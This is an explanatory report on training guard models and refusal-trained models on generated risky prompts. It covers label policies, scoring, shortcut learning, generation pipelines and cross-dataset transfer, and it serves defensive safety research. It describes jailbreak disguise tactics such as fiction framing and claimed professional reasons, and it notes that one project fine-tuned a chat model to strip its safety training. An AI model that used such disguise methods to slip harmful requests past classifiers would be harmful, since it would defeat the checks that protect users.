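# Training language models on generated risky prompts: does recognition of risk transfer to new requests?

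## What it means to recognise a risky prompt

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and the text a user sends it is a prompt. Most prompts to chatbots such as ChatGPT ask for information, writing or help with code. A small share ask for things the developer does not want the model to assist with, such as fraud, harassment or violence, so developers train models to recognise these requests. The training takes a great many examples, and language models now write a large part of them. An example written by a model is called a generated, or synthetic, prompt, since no person typed it for their own purposes. A model that has learned from generated prompts can do very well on a test of recognition, but the meaning of its score is less clear. The model may have learned what makes a request harmful, or it may only have become familiar with the kind of text in its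 training set.

### Risky under which policy?

A risky prompt is a request that a system should flag or refuse under a stated safety policy. The text alone doesn't determine whether a prompt is risky, so someone has to write rules for which requests count. People or models then apply these rules, called the dataset's label policy, to mark prompts as safe or unsafe.

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), which describes IBM's models for detecting risk, includes one such policy, a page of instructions for annotators. A prompt is unsafe if it falls under bias, jailbreaking (manipulating a model into producing what it should not), violence, profanity, sexual content or unethical behaviour, or if common sense suggests that a model should not answer it. The examples of harmful prompts include a request for swearwords to use on a neighbour and a question, put as idle curiosity,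 about how people usually choose their passwords. OpenAI's 2022 moderation policy, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), has five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The password question fits none of them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), from Alibaba, adds copyright violation and politically sensitive topics, which are not separate categories in the other two policies.

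These differences can change scores a lot. Qwen3Guard sorts prompts into safe, unsafe and "controversial", a label for cases on which reasonable policies differ. Users can count controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On the Aegis test set, the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, has an F1 score (out of 100) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, loose mode does better, with 81.3 against 68.8 for strict mode. Much of the fall of more than 20 points in strict mode between the two datasets comes from a disagreement between their rules, but someone who tested only that mode might conclude that the model had failed to generalise.

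*CourtGuard* (2026) ran into the same problem when judging several public datasets under one common policy, which required reversing some of the original labels. The paper adds that a reversed label was not necessarily a mistake, since each dataset has its own definition of harm. The Qwen Team found that this inconsistency was worse for prompts than for responses. It guesses that some datasets label a borderline prompt safe because they assume the model will answer it harmlessly, while others label it unsafe.

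*S-EVAL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a rival definition, in which a prompt is risky if its purpose is to trigger harmful output from a model. This suits the paper's aim of finding where models fail. It suits the study of recognition less well, because a prompt that no longer triggers harmful output from a newer model stops being useful for finding failures, while its label under a written policy does not change.

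People disagree about which prompts are harmful even when they apply the same policy. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, had three annotators judge each prompt in their test set and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for prompt harmfulness was 0.55, which is moderate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives three causes of such disagreement: annotators misapply the task (for instance, they judge the prompt when asked about the response), the policy leaves a case open, or the annotators hold different values. So departing from the official label on a borderline prompt doesn't necessarily mean that a model has misunderstood anything, and matching every such label may mean that it has picked up the habits of one group of annotators.

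### Guard models and refusal training

Developers can train a separate model, called a guard model, to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They can also train the answering model itself to decline risky prompts, which is called refusal training. Many systems use both.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how an ordinary guard model, or safety classifier, learns. People collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples and label them under a policy. The classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. It can therefore learn to use any regularity that separates the two groups, including ones nobody intended.

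One remedy is to give the model the policy along with the prompt, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the written rules. Long policies are also hard to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with policies of about twenty rules each and asked which rules had been broken. GPT-5.5, the best of the fifteen models they tested, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. It managed 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policy around invented concepts, so that familiar ideas of harm were no help. The scoring is strict, since missing one rule makes the whole answer wrong, but the drop from 54.0% to 12.9% suggests that even strong models rely on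 a prior sense of what is unsafe.

Classic refusal training also depends on a yes-or-no judgement of the prompt. The model complies in full if the prompt is safe and declines if it is not. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI moved away from this approach. When o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, was asked for the same technical information in two wordings, it answered the neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspect. For GPT-5, the company switched to a reward that multiplies the response's helpfulness score by its safety score, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is. A model trained this way often gives a general, harmless answer where an older one would have refused, so a count of refusals no longer shows which prompts it recognised as risky.

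Rao and colleagues draw a related distinction using the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A model may answer it or mistakenly refuse it, and either response is harmless. Whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused need separate labels.

### Why developers generate the prompts

Real harmful requests are scarce, which makes them hard to collect as training material. Markov and colleagues found that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At the second rate, collecting a thousand examples would mean reading nearly six million randomly drawn prompts. Broader definitions give higher figures. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 7.10% of some ten thousand prompts to a public chatbot as toxic. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues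 (2025), in *ShareChat*, ran OpenAI's moderation tool over conversations that users had chosen to share, and it flagged 2.9% of user turns. They compare this with 6.05% for WildChat and 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections of chatbot conversations. These three percentages come from a classifier and include its errors.

Most real prompts are unavailable to outside researchers because they are private and the companies that run the large chatbots hold the logs. Yuan and colleagues could test OpenAI's models on about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT prompts, which a university group could not do. Lin and colleagues had no access to such logs, so they used prompts from the demonstration site of an open model. Because these might still contain personal details, they labelled the prompts themselves rather than hiring crowd workers. WildChat offered people a chatbot in return for consent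 to publish their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) rates it as probably the best public dataset of its kind, but not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users, since heavy users dominate it.

Real requests also cluster in a few categories. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) drew harmful prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found the pool heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and the sexual exploitation of children. The paper had to cap each category so that none would dominate the sample. A guard model trained on the uncapped pool would get few examples involving election fraud or bad medical advice.

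Generated prompts avoid all of these difficulties, because a developer can produce as many as needed, on any topic, without using anyone's private information. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses synthetic data to address problems of coverage, adaptability and privacy, and *Fence* (2026) adds the cost of human annotation to that list. The resulting mixtures can be lopsided. For example, only 944 of the 86,759 items in Rao and colleagues' training set are harmful prompts from real users. *Fence* also notes that developers find it hard to ensure that generated prompts resemble real ones in meaning and distribution.

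### How researchers score recognition

Take an invented test of 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are unsafe under the label policy.

| | Guard model flags | Guard model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Suppose a model is tested on 100 unsafe prompts and 900 safe ones, and it flags 80 of the unsafe prompts and 45 of the safe ones. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts the model catches, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe prompts it wrongly flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 71%. Accuracy is a poor guide because a model that flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time. Markov and colleagues stopped using simple agreement to check their annotators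 for this reason.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model that gains one by sacrificing the other scores poorly. Lin and colleagues found both kinds of failure on real users' prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%, so its flags were mostly right, but it missed about 88% of the prompts it should have flagged. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, had a recall of 77.3% and a precision of 6.3%, so about fifteen of every sixteen flags were false alarms. Their F1 scores, 20.6 and 11.6, are both low but don't show that the faults are opposite, so it helps to report precision and recall alongside F1.

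F1 also depends on how common unsafe prompts are in the test. With the same recall of 80% and false positive rate of 5%, F1 rises to 86% if half of the prompts are unsafe. If only 3% are unsafe, which is near the share that moderation tools flag in some public conversations, F1 falls to 47% and two flags in three are wrong, even though the model has not changed. Generated test sets are often balanced by design, as is the one in *Poly-Guard* (2025), but real traffic never is. A fall in F1 between them therefore does not by itself show that recognition has failed to transfer. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the mixture in this way.

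The usual measure for an answering model is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Rao and colleagues report that their guard model, placed between users and an answering model, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluations also need to count wrongly refused safe prompts. *Poly-Guard* applies the term to guard models, where an attack succeeds if it gets an unsafe prompt past the guard.

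### Six explanations of a high score

Suppose a guard model trained on generated prompts scores 95% on a test. We can work out why using a harmless example from OpenAI, in which a video game forum wants to classify posts about cheating. Say the forum flags requests for help with cheating, and its training set includes the prompt "How do I see through walls in ranked matches?", labelled "unsafe".

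The test may contain a prompt from the training data. A model that has memorised the prompt and its label will classify it correctly, but that result is not evidence of how it would classify any other prompt. Researchers call this overlap "contamination", and the term also covers close copies of training prompts.

Even if the test contains no exact copies of training prompts, it may contain a close paraphrase of one, such as "How can I see through the walls in a ranked match?" A model that gives each new prompt the label of the most similar training prompt would get this right. But it would also flag "How do I stop seeing through walls in ranked matches?", a harmless question from a player with a graphics fault.

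The model may instead rely on a single word. If "aimbot", the name for software that aims on a player's behalf, occurs in most of the unsafe training prompts and few of the safe ones, the model can score well by flagging the word, but it will also flag a moderator who asks how to detect aimbots. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but isn't what makes a request harmful. Markov and colleagues found that their own classifier could overfit to the template "X is hateful", whatever X was. To correct this, they wrote sentences from a fixed insulting template, with either a group of people or an object, such as a blanket, as the subject. With 69,000 of these in the training set, the classifier's average score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale from 0 to 1 that summarises precision at every level of recall. A gain of that size implies that the classifier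 had relied heavily on single words and phrases.

A guard model could also take a subtler shortcut by relying on the generating model's style. Suppose one language model wrote all the forum's unsafe examples and often opened with "As a competitive player, I would like to know", while the safe examples came from real posts. The guard model could learn to tell machine prose from human prose without learning anything about cheating. In the public training set of Rao and colleagues, by their own counts, roughly 60% of the generated prompts are harmful, against about 22% of those that human annotators wrote, so authorship alone partly predicts the label. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 generating models and has each one write a risky prompt together with a harmless lookalike. Since the same model writes both prompts, its style should not reveal which one is risky.

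A model can also learn to recognise risk, but only within one topic. It may recognise every request for help with seeing through walls in a game, whatever the wording or author, but miss a player who asks a friend to lose on purpose. Testing the model on reworded requests about seeing through walls will not reveal this limit.

Developers hope the model will learn to recognise harmful intent across topics and wordings. Such a model would flag "My rival always wins on a fast connection, what would slow his down?" even though the sentence contains no cheating vocabulary and describes a trick that does not appear in the training set. It would let through "How does anti-cheat software spot people who see through walls?"

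These explanations can all apply to one model, which may have memorised some prompts, respond to a cue word on one topic and to intent on another. A score averaged over the whole test combines all three behaviours, but they lead to different errors, so experiments can separate them.

### A working definition of understanding

In this report, a model shows that it understands a risky prompt by labelling it correctly when the intent or the wording changes. The label should change when the intent does, even if the wording is nearly the same, and it should stay the same when only the wording changes. "How do I see through walls?" and "How do I stop others seeing through walls?" test whether the model notices a change in intent. They are a matched pair, which means that they are alike in topic and wording but only one is harmful. "My opponents hide too well, what would let me watch them anyway?"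 tests whether the label stays the same, because it rewords the first question.

The test needs both rewordings and matched pairs. A model that flags every mention of walls will give the same label to many rewordings of a request but fail the matched pair. If a model has instead learned to treat "stop" as a sign of innocence, it will pass the matched pair but may miss the reworded request. The topics also have to vary, because otherwise a model with a rule for only one topic would pass.

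"Intent" here means the purpose that a prompt states or strongly implies, judged under the label policy, because the writer's actual purpose cannot be known from the text. Yuan and colleagues also classify intent from the prompt alone and concede that the result can be subjective. The definition therefore applies best to prompts on which the policy is clear. When annotators are evenly split, there is no correct label for the model to keep or change.

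The definition concerns behaviour. A model that meets it sorts requests as someone who understood the policy would. Labelling tests cannot settle whether the model has any inner experience of doing so. A guard model may also meet the definition only in part, such as for harassment in English but not for fraud or for harassment in Korean.

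## How risky prompts are generated and used in training

Developers who train a guard model on generated prompts follow roughly the same steps. They write rules for what counts as harmful and ask a language model for requests that break them. They rewrite some of these requests to make the harm harder to see, and add harmless requests that look similar. Then they label the prompts, remove duplicates and faulty text, and train the guard model on the rest. Any of these steps can introduce a shortcut, meaning a surface feature that lets the model label prompts without recognizing harm. Several of the steps are there mainly to remove such shortcuts.

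Three projects from 2024 used an early form of the method. Rao and colleagues built the training set for a guard model called WildGuard, and Padhi and colleagues did the same for IBM's Granite Guardian. Yuan and colleagues generated the 220,000 prompts of S-Eval in much the same way, but to test chatbots rather than train guard models. Two reports from 2026, *HALOGUARD 1.0* from the company Astroware AI and *SingGuard-NSFA* from Ant Group, describe designs that do more to keep models from learning shortcuts. HaloGuard takes its general idea from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which also learn from data generated from written rules.

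Suppose the video game forum's chatbot must not help players fix matches to rise in the rankings, and the forum's developers want a guard model that recognises such requests.

### Writing the rules

A model given only a vague instruction tends to return a few typical requests, so developers split harm into narrow topics and generate prompts for each. S-Eval covers 102 risks in eight areas. Rao and colleagues listed narrower topics, such as body shaming, by hand under WildGuard's 13 categories. *SingGuard-NSFA* lists 185 variants of risk to AI agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as running code or changing files. It covers requests for malware and attempts to extract private data, but leaves out violence and pornography.

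*HALOGUARD 1.0* has the most detailed categories, with 2,940 subcategories in 46 rule files. Seventeen of the files, with 524 subcategories, cover harmless subjects such as cooking and programming, and the other 29 mix harmful subcategories with safe ones. Each harmful subcategory has a list of words that it shares with innocent requests and a list of the innocent requests that a model could most easily confuse with it. For arson, the first list includes "accelerant" and the second includes analyzing fire investigation reports.

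Giving the generator narrow topics makes its prompts more varied, so it is harder for a guard model to rely on a few typical cases. But the model could still learn many topics separately without connecting them, so a large number of subcategories is weak evidence that it would recognise a harm the rules don't cover.

The forum's rule might have a subcategory for getting an opponent to lose on purpose, which players call "throwing". Its list of shared words would include "throw", "ranked" and "climb". Its list of innocent requests would include questions from players who want to report an opponent they suspect of throwing.

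### Generating plain requests

The developer next gives a language model the topic, its definition and sometimes a few examples, and asks it to write several requests. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 for this, and Padhi and colleagues used two open models from the Mixtral family. Yuan and colleagues also supplied keywords and documents from the web to make the prompts more varied and factual.

Many models refuse to write harmful requests, so Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, Qwen-14B-Chat, to undo its safety training. When HaloGuard's developers used language models to translate their harmful prompts, the models typically refused between 5% and 20% of them, depending on the language, and more in low-resource languages. These uneven refusals make the mix of safe and unsafe examples differ between languages for reasons unrelated to harm.

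For the forum, a generator might write, "How can I convince my friend to throw our ranked matches so that I can climb the rankings faster?" The sentence is grammatical, names the offence and states the purpose, but few players would type it. Generated prompts are often too clean in this way. If every harmful example spells out the offence, a guard model may learn to rely on explicit statements and miss vaguer requests. If the safe examples come from real people, the model can also use tidy prose to tell which examples are harmful.

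### Borrowing the style of real prompts

To make generated prompts less clean, *HALOGUARD 1.0* shows the generator an existing prompt on a related topic and has it copy the length, tone and vocabulary. The generator writes the harmful prompt and its safe counterpart together, so both have the same style. Its developers noticed that models write longer prompts than requested, so they adjusted the requested lengths to compensate and kept very short fragments from being expanded. A second rewriting pass makes some of the prompts sound more human.

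However, only part of the style HaloGuard borrows comes from humans. Of the about 161,000 records in its pool of existing material, 10,685 come from ToxicChat and WildChat, the two sources that consist of real chatbot users' prompts, while 49,550 come from WildGuard, whose prompts are mostly generated. HaloGuard limits the influence of its largest sources when it draws from the pool, but some of its prompts must still imitate the style of another language model.

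*SingGuard-NSFA* relies on its 74 generating models instead. Each model writes both prompts of a pair, which helps keep style from revealing the label. This does not make the prompts resemble those of real users, so the guard model may still perform poorly on real prompts.

If the forum's generator copies the style of a real post, the request might become "how do i get my mate to throw ranked so i climb faster".

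### Rewriting requests into indirect forms

People often disguise requests that a chatbot would refuse, for example by putting them in a story, claiming a professional reason or breaking them into parts. Developers imitate this by rewriting plain requests. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to separate the tactic from the purpose in potentially harmful conversations with real users, then rewrote each generated prompt using a combination of two to seven tactics. Padhi and colleagues used 24 strategies, one or three at a time. S-Eval includes a gentler kind of rewriting, which replaces alarming words with vaguer ones or adds a respectable background.

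Rewriting makes alarming words a less reliable sign of harm, because many harmful prompts no longer contain them. But if only harmful prompts are disguised, the guard model can learn to treat disguise itself as a sign of harm and flag a novelist's request for help with a villain. The remedy is to disguise safe prompts as well. WildGuard's training set has 15,778 harmful and 15,750 safe prompts in rewritten form. Of its plain generated prompts, 16,513 are harmful and 6,017 are safe, so a direct request written by GPT-4 is still more likely to be harmful than safe. Padhi and colleagues describe applying their strategies to harmful prompts but do not describe a matching set of disguised safe ones. *HALOGUARD 1.0* applies the same disguises to both prompts in a pair.

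Translation caused this problem in an early version of HaloGuard. Only the harmful training prompts were translated, so the model learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers then translated safe prompts too, but describe this as a partial fix. In their own evaluation, the smaller of the two final models wrongly flagged 22.1% of safe prompts in English, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil.

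The proportion of harmful examples cannot explain these last two figures. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 45.4% of the English data, so a model that had only learned which languages contain more harm would flag Indic prompts less often. HaloGuard's developers attribute the figures to having too few training examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests in those languages. This is plausible, but they have not yet tested it by adding such examples.

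The forum's request might now read, "me and my mate keep getting matched at 4am and he doesnt care about his rank, whats the quickest way to make that work for me". It no longer contains any of the words on the rule's list, but its purpose is still fairly clear.

### Generating safe look-alikes

WildGuard's safe look-alikes follow ten patterns from XSTest, a test made up of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and, for comparison, harmful ones. One pattern is figurative language, as in "What's the best way to fire away with questions in a debate?" Another is privacy in fiction, as in a request for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*. Rao and colleagues also generated safe questions about sensitive subjects, such as the motives behind the September 11 attacks.

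Padhi and colleagues adapted the same instruction for Granite Guardian and kept its example, a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. Two training sets from different organisations can therefore be generated from similar instructions. A guard model trained on one set would have learned from prompts similar to the other's look-alikes, even if no prompt appeared in both.

Many of these look-alikes share only a word with a harmful request. A guard model that links topics to labels can correctly label the question about debates as safe just by recognizing its topic. For every harmful subcategory, *HALOGUARD 1.0* adds a safe mirror, which keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose. These mirrors are harder to classify because a model can't infer the label from the topic or the alarming word.

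The mirrors may introduce clues of their own. Each mirror's new purpose comes from a list of nine, which includes law, history, statistics, journalism and the detection of crime. The instructions for each mirror also name four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or similar references. A guard model could learn that historical framing or the name of an agency means "safe", and someone could then add either to a harmful request. HaloGuard partly guards against this by telling the generator not to accept harmful requests framed as history or fiction as safe examples. Changing only a few words between the two prompts would leave fewer clues, but HaloGuard's developers decided against this because they wanted every safe example to be something a user might plausibly send.

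Every harmful subcategory has a mirror, but not every individual prompt does. In the pool from which the developers compiled the training set, 231,231 records carry a pair identifier, while plain, undisguised prompts alone number 623,336.

Of the 1,259,451 records in the finished dataset, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are safe but close to a rule, and 17.2% are harmless prompts not tied to any one rule. The last group is included because a guard model trained mostly on dangerous subjects may start to flag anything unfamiliar.

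The safe mirror of the forum's request might be: "how do i tell if some guy is throwing ranked so his mate climbs faster".

### Labelling the prompts

A generated prompt starts with the label its generator intended, but that label can be wrong. A generator asked for a harmful request may produce a harmless one, and rewriting a prompt may remove the harm without changing the label. Developers therefore check the labels, usually with other models. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4, whose labels matched human judgements of whether a prompt was harmful on 92% of 500 items. An error rate of about one in twelve is tolerable if the errors are random, but if they cluster on one kind of request, the guard model will learn to misjudge that kind of request.

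Rao and colleagues labelled the prompts from real users with OpenAI's moderation tool, which missed about 88% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. Some of the real prompts labelled safe in WildGuard's training set may therefore be harmful, and if so, they trained the model to classify harmful requests in ordinary users' language as safe.

Padhi and colleagues used more human labour. Three people judged each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs, with prompts taken from an existing human-written dataset. The researchers then ran a first version of the guard model on unused prompts from that dataset, and the annotators labelled 1,000 items on which it was least certain. The annotators later labelled about 2,000 generated examples. Choosing uncertain items is a sensible use of annotators' time because these items lie near the decision boundary, where a model that relies on a shortcut is most likely to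 fail.

*SingGuard-NSFA* checks its training labels with two models and its test labels with seven. A test prompt keeps a label if at least four of the seven models agree on it, and the developers discard a prompt as ambiguous if neither label gets four votes. But when all seven models give a yes-or-no answer, one label always gets at least four votes, so the rule keeps even prompts that split the models four to three. It can discard a prompt only if some of the models fail to give a usable answer.

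BARRED, another method from 2026, makes training data from less material, using only a policy definition and a few unlabelled examples. It checks the data by having models debate it. Debate could expose one model's careless label, but it would be less likely to expose a misreading of the policy that all the models share.

Strict agreement also has a drawback, because developers who keep only the prompts on which every judge agrees will lose many borderline cases. One example is the forum's 4 a.m. message, since the player might only want tips for practising with a friend. The guard model then trains on clear cases, and developers can't use a test filtered in the same way to find out how it handles borderline ones.

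### Filtering and splitting

Generators produce near-duplicate prompts, which developers remove. Rao and colleagues used MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many short sequences of words two texts share, with a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing near-duplicates leaves a guard model fewer variants of the same prompt to memorise. MinHash compares wording rather than meaning, so it would keep both "get my mate to throw ranked" and "persuade a friend to lose to me deliberately". A very strict threshold would also delete one prompt from a closely matched pair, and such pairs are the most useful material for keeping a model from learning shortcuts.

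Other filters remove text that is not a prompt. HaloGuard's developers found a refusal in Swahili that their pipeline had stored as a harmless prompt, because the filter searched for refusals in English. They replaced that filter with one that compares meanings across languages. Filters can also reject valid examples. In a trial with Amharic, a model that checked whether translations had kept their harmful intent rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review and a separate check found accurate. The developers switched the model off for Amharic because it would have removed nearly all of the harmful examples.

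The developer then sets some prompts aside for testing. If the developer chooses them at random from a collection like S-Eval, which has 20,000 base prompts and ten attack versions of each, almost every request in the test set will also appear in the training set in another form. *HALOGUARD 1.0* avoids this by keeping a base prompt, its mirror, its disguised versions and its translations in the same set. *SingGuard-NSFA* writes its test prompts from separate instructions and removes any that closely resemble a training prompt.

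These precautions rule out the easiest forms of memorisation. But the training and test prompts share rules, a general method and often the models that generated them, so such a test still measures performance on familiar material.

### Fine-tuning on a finished pair

After these steps the forum has a pair of training examples:

| Prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| how do i get my mate to throw ranked so i climb faster | unsafe, match fixing |
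| how do i tell if some guy is throwing ranked so his mate climbs faster | safe |

Fine-tuning means further training of a model that can already handle language. WildGuard began as Mistral-7B, and HaloGuard as two models from the Qwen3.5 family with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. The model reads a prompt and assigns a probability to each possible label. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a prompt *x* whose correct label consists of the text units *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, *HALOGUARD 1.0* gives it as

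loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)].

If the label is a single token, the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. The loss counts only the label, so it doesn't train the model to write risky prompts. In refusal training, the developer replaces the label with a suitable response.

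This formula has no term for intent, so a model is pushed to learn intent only when the examples make every other cue unreliable. In the forum's pair, "throw", "ranked", "climb" and the careless typing appear in both the safe and the unsafe prompt, so none of them is enough to distinguish the two. But "how do i tell" appears only in the safe prompt, and a model could learn that phrase instead of intent. To prevent this, the developers would need another pair, perhaps with the unsafe request "how do i tell my mate to throw ranked without the mods noticing".

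A guard model may also have gained some of its ability before fine-tuning. Padhi and colleagues got better results when they started from a version of Granite already trained to follow instructions than when they started from the raw model. They suspect that most such versions have been through safety training and already distinguish desirable from undesirable text. If they are right, the model did not learn all of its ability from the generated prompts, and measuring how much it did learn from them requires knowing its score before fine-tuning.

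### What the developers' own experiments show

Rao and colleagues ran ablations on WildGuard's training set, removing one main source at a time and repeating the training. By their count, 75,380 of the set's 86,759 items (87%) were generated.

| Source of the prompts | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, each with a refusing and a complying response | 35,642 | 41.1% |
| Generated, prompt only | 36,237 | 41.8% |
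| Generated for responses that are hard to classify | 3,501 | 4.0% |
| Human annotators, from earlier datasets | 9,491 | 10.9% |
| Real chatbot users | 1,888 | 2.2% |

They then measured how well each version of the model recognised harmful prompts on five public tests and on their own test set, which they generated with the same process as the training data. All results in this table are self-reported.

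| Training set | Average F1, public tests | F1, WildGuard's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| Without rewritten generated prompts | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| Without plain generated prompts | 83.6 | 89.8 |
| Without real users' prompts | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| Without annotators' prompts | 84.8 | 86.8 |

Removing the rewritten prompts from training lowered F1 on the disguised part of WildGuard's own test from 85.5 to 77.1. The same process produced those test prompts, so the drop shows that the model learned the tactics in its training set, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model would recognise others.

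Removing the real users' prompts (1,888 items, or about one in fifty) barely changed results on WildGuard's own test but lowered F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which consists of real prompts. Losing so few items cannot explain that drop, so the real prompts must have supplied something that more than 75,000 generated items lacked. Two possibilities are the real prompts' style and the kinds of request that real users make, but the ablation cannot separate them.

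The plain generated prompts show the reverse pattern to the rewritten ones. Removing them lowered the public average by 2.5 points but raised the score on WildGuard's own test by 0.9 points. That rise may be chance, but a developer who looked only at WildGuard's own test might have concluded that these prompts were useless.

There is less evidence for the 2026 designs. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports an F1 of at least 94% for all four of its models on test sets that its own pipeline produced. *HALOGUARD 1.0* reports an average F1 of 90.9 for its smaller model on seven public tests, compared with 87.0 for the best competitor tested. Both results are the developers' own, and *HALOGUARD 1.0* gives two different false positive rates for its larger model, 3.5% in one table and 4.7% in another.

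HaloGuard's biggest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuard's test, where it beats the best competitor by 7.9 and 7.0 points. Its developers had used the training portions of both datasets as sources of style and difficult examples. On the three tests that supplied no such material, its smaller model leads by 2.7 points on one, ties on another and trails by 1.3 points on the third. Familiarity with the datasets could explain part of this pattern, but probably not all of it, since HaloGuard also beats WildGuard itself on WildGuard's test.

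HaloGuard's developers also reviewed 1,420 of their models' apparent errors and decided the public test's label was wrong in 731 of them. They judged 77% of the missed harmful prompts to be mislabelled, but only 3% of the false alarms. Some of their examples are persuasive, such as "Write a plan for world domination", which the test had labelled harmful. But they applied HaloGuard's own rules, so the corrected scores mainly measure how well the models follow the policy they were trained on.

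No experiment in the report isolates the effect of the safe mirrors or the borrowed style. The high scores could be due as much to the size of the dataset or the newer base model as to either technique. To test the mirrors, the developers would have to train the same model on the same number of prompts, with ordinary safe examples in place of the mirrors.

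## Tests on other datasets and on real users' prompts

A guard model that has learned only patterns specific to its training set should do worse on prompts that other people collected. Researchers check this by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. The new prompts usually have different authors, cover different topics and are labeled under a different policy. These differences make the test more demanding than one on prompts from the developer's own pipeline, but they also make a low score harder to explain, since any of them could have caused it.

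### Three datasets and nine scores

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained the same models separately on three datasets, WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0, and tested each trained model on all three. Most of the training prompts in WildGuardMix, the dataset of Rao and colleagues, are generated. ToxicChat consists of real users' prompts that Lin and colleagues took from an open model's demonstration site. The origin of Nvidia's AEGIS 2.0 is less clear. Islam and Surdeanu describe it as a mixture that includes generated attacks, while Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EXPGUARD*, count it among human-written datasets.

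Islam and Surdeanu's simplest model is a classifier trained only on prompts and their labels. Its larger version has 304 million parameters and got these F1 scores (out of 100), averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.4 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.5 | 87.1 | 59.3 |
| ToxicChat | 75.8 | 66.3 | 74.5 |

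On every test, the classifier trained on the same dataset scores highest. The classifier trained on WildGuardMix loses 5.6 points when tested on AEGIS 2.0 and 27.8 when tested on ToxicChat. The smaller loss may be an underestimate, since about a tenth of the AEGIS 2.0 test prompts nearly match a WildGuardMix training prompt in wording. The other scores in the table are evidence against concluding from the larger loss that a model trained on generated prompts cannot recognise real ones.

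Even a classifier trained on ToxicChat scores only 74.5 on it. So 12.6 points of the 27.8-point gap remain when the training and test prompts come from the same users, and unfamiliarity can account for at most the other 15.2. Transfer is also poor in the opposite direction. The classifier trained on ToxicChat's real prompts scores 66.3 on WildGuardMix, 20.8 points below the one trained on WildGuardMix. ToxicChat is much smaller, which may explain part of that difference, but training on real prompts doesn't guarantee good results on other datasets.

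Model size also matters. Rao and colleagues' guard model, WildGuard, has 7 billion parameters and also learned from WildGuardMix. In tests by Choi and colleagues, it scored 88.7 on the WildGuardMix test and 70.7 on ToxicChat, a drop of 18 points, compared with nearly 28 for the smaller classifier. Since both models learned from the same dataset, much of WildGuard's lead on ToxicChat probably comes from what the larger model had learned before fine-tuning.

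### How the share of unsafe prompts changes F1

In the 2024 version of ToxicChat that Islam and Surdeanu used, just under 7% of the prompts are unsafe, while WildGuardMix has a far more even mix of safe and unsafe prompts. As the first section showed, a smaller share of unsafe prompts lowers F1 even if the model's behavior doesn't change.

A guard model with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% would have an F1 of 89.5 if half the prompts were unsafe. If only 140 of 2,000 prompts (7%) were unsafe, it would flag 119 of them but also 93 safe prompts, and its F1 would fall to 67.6.

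The size of the fall depends mainly on the false positive rate.

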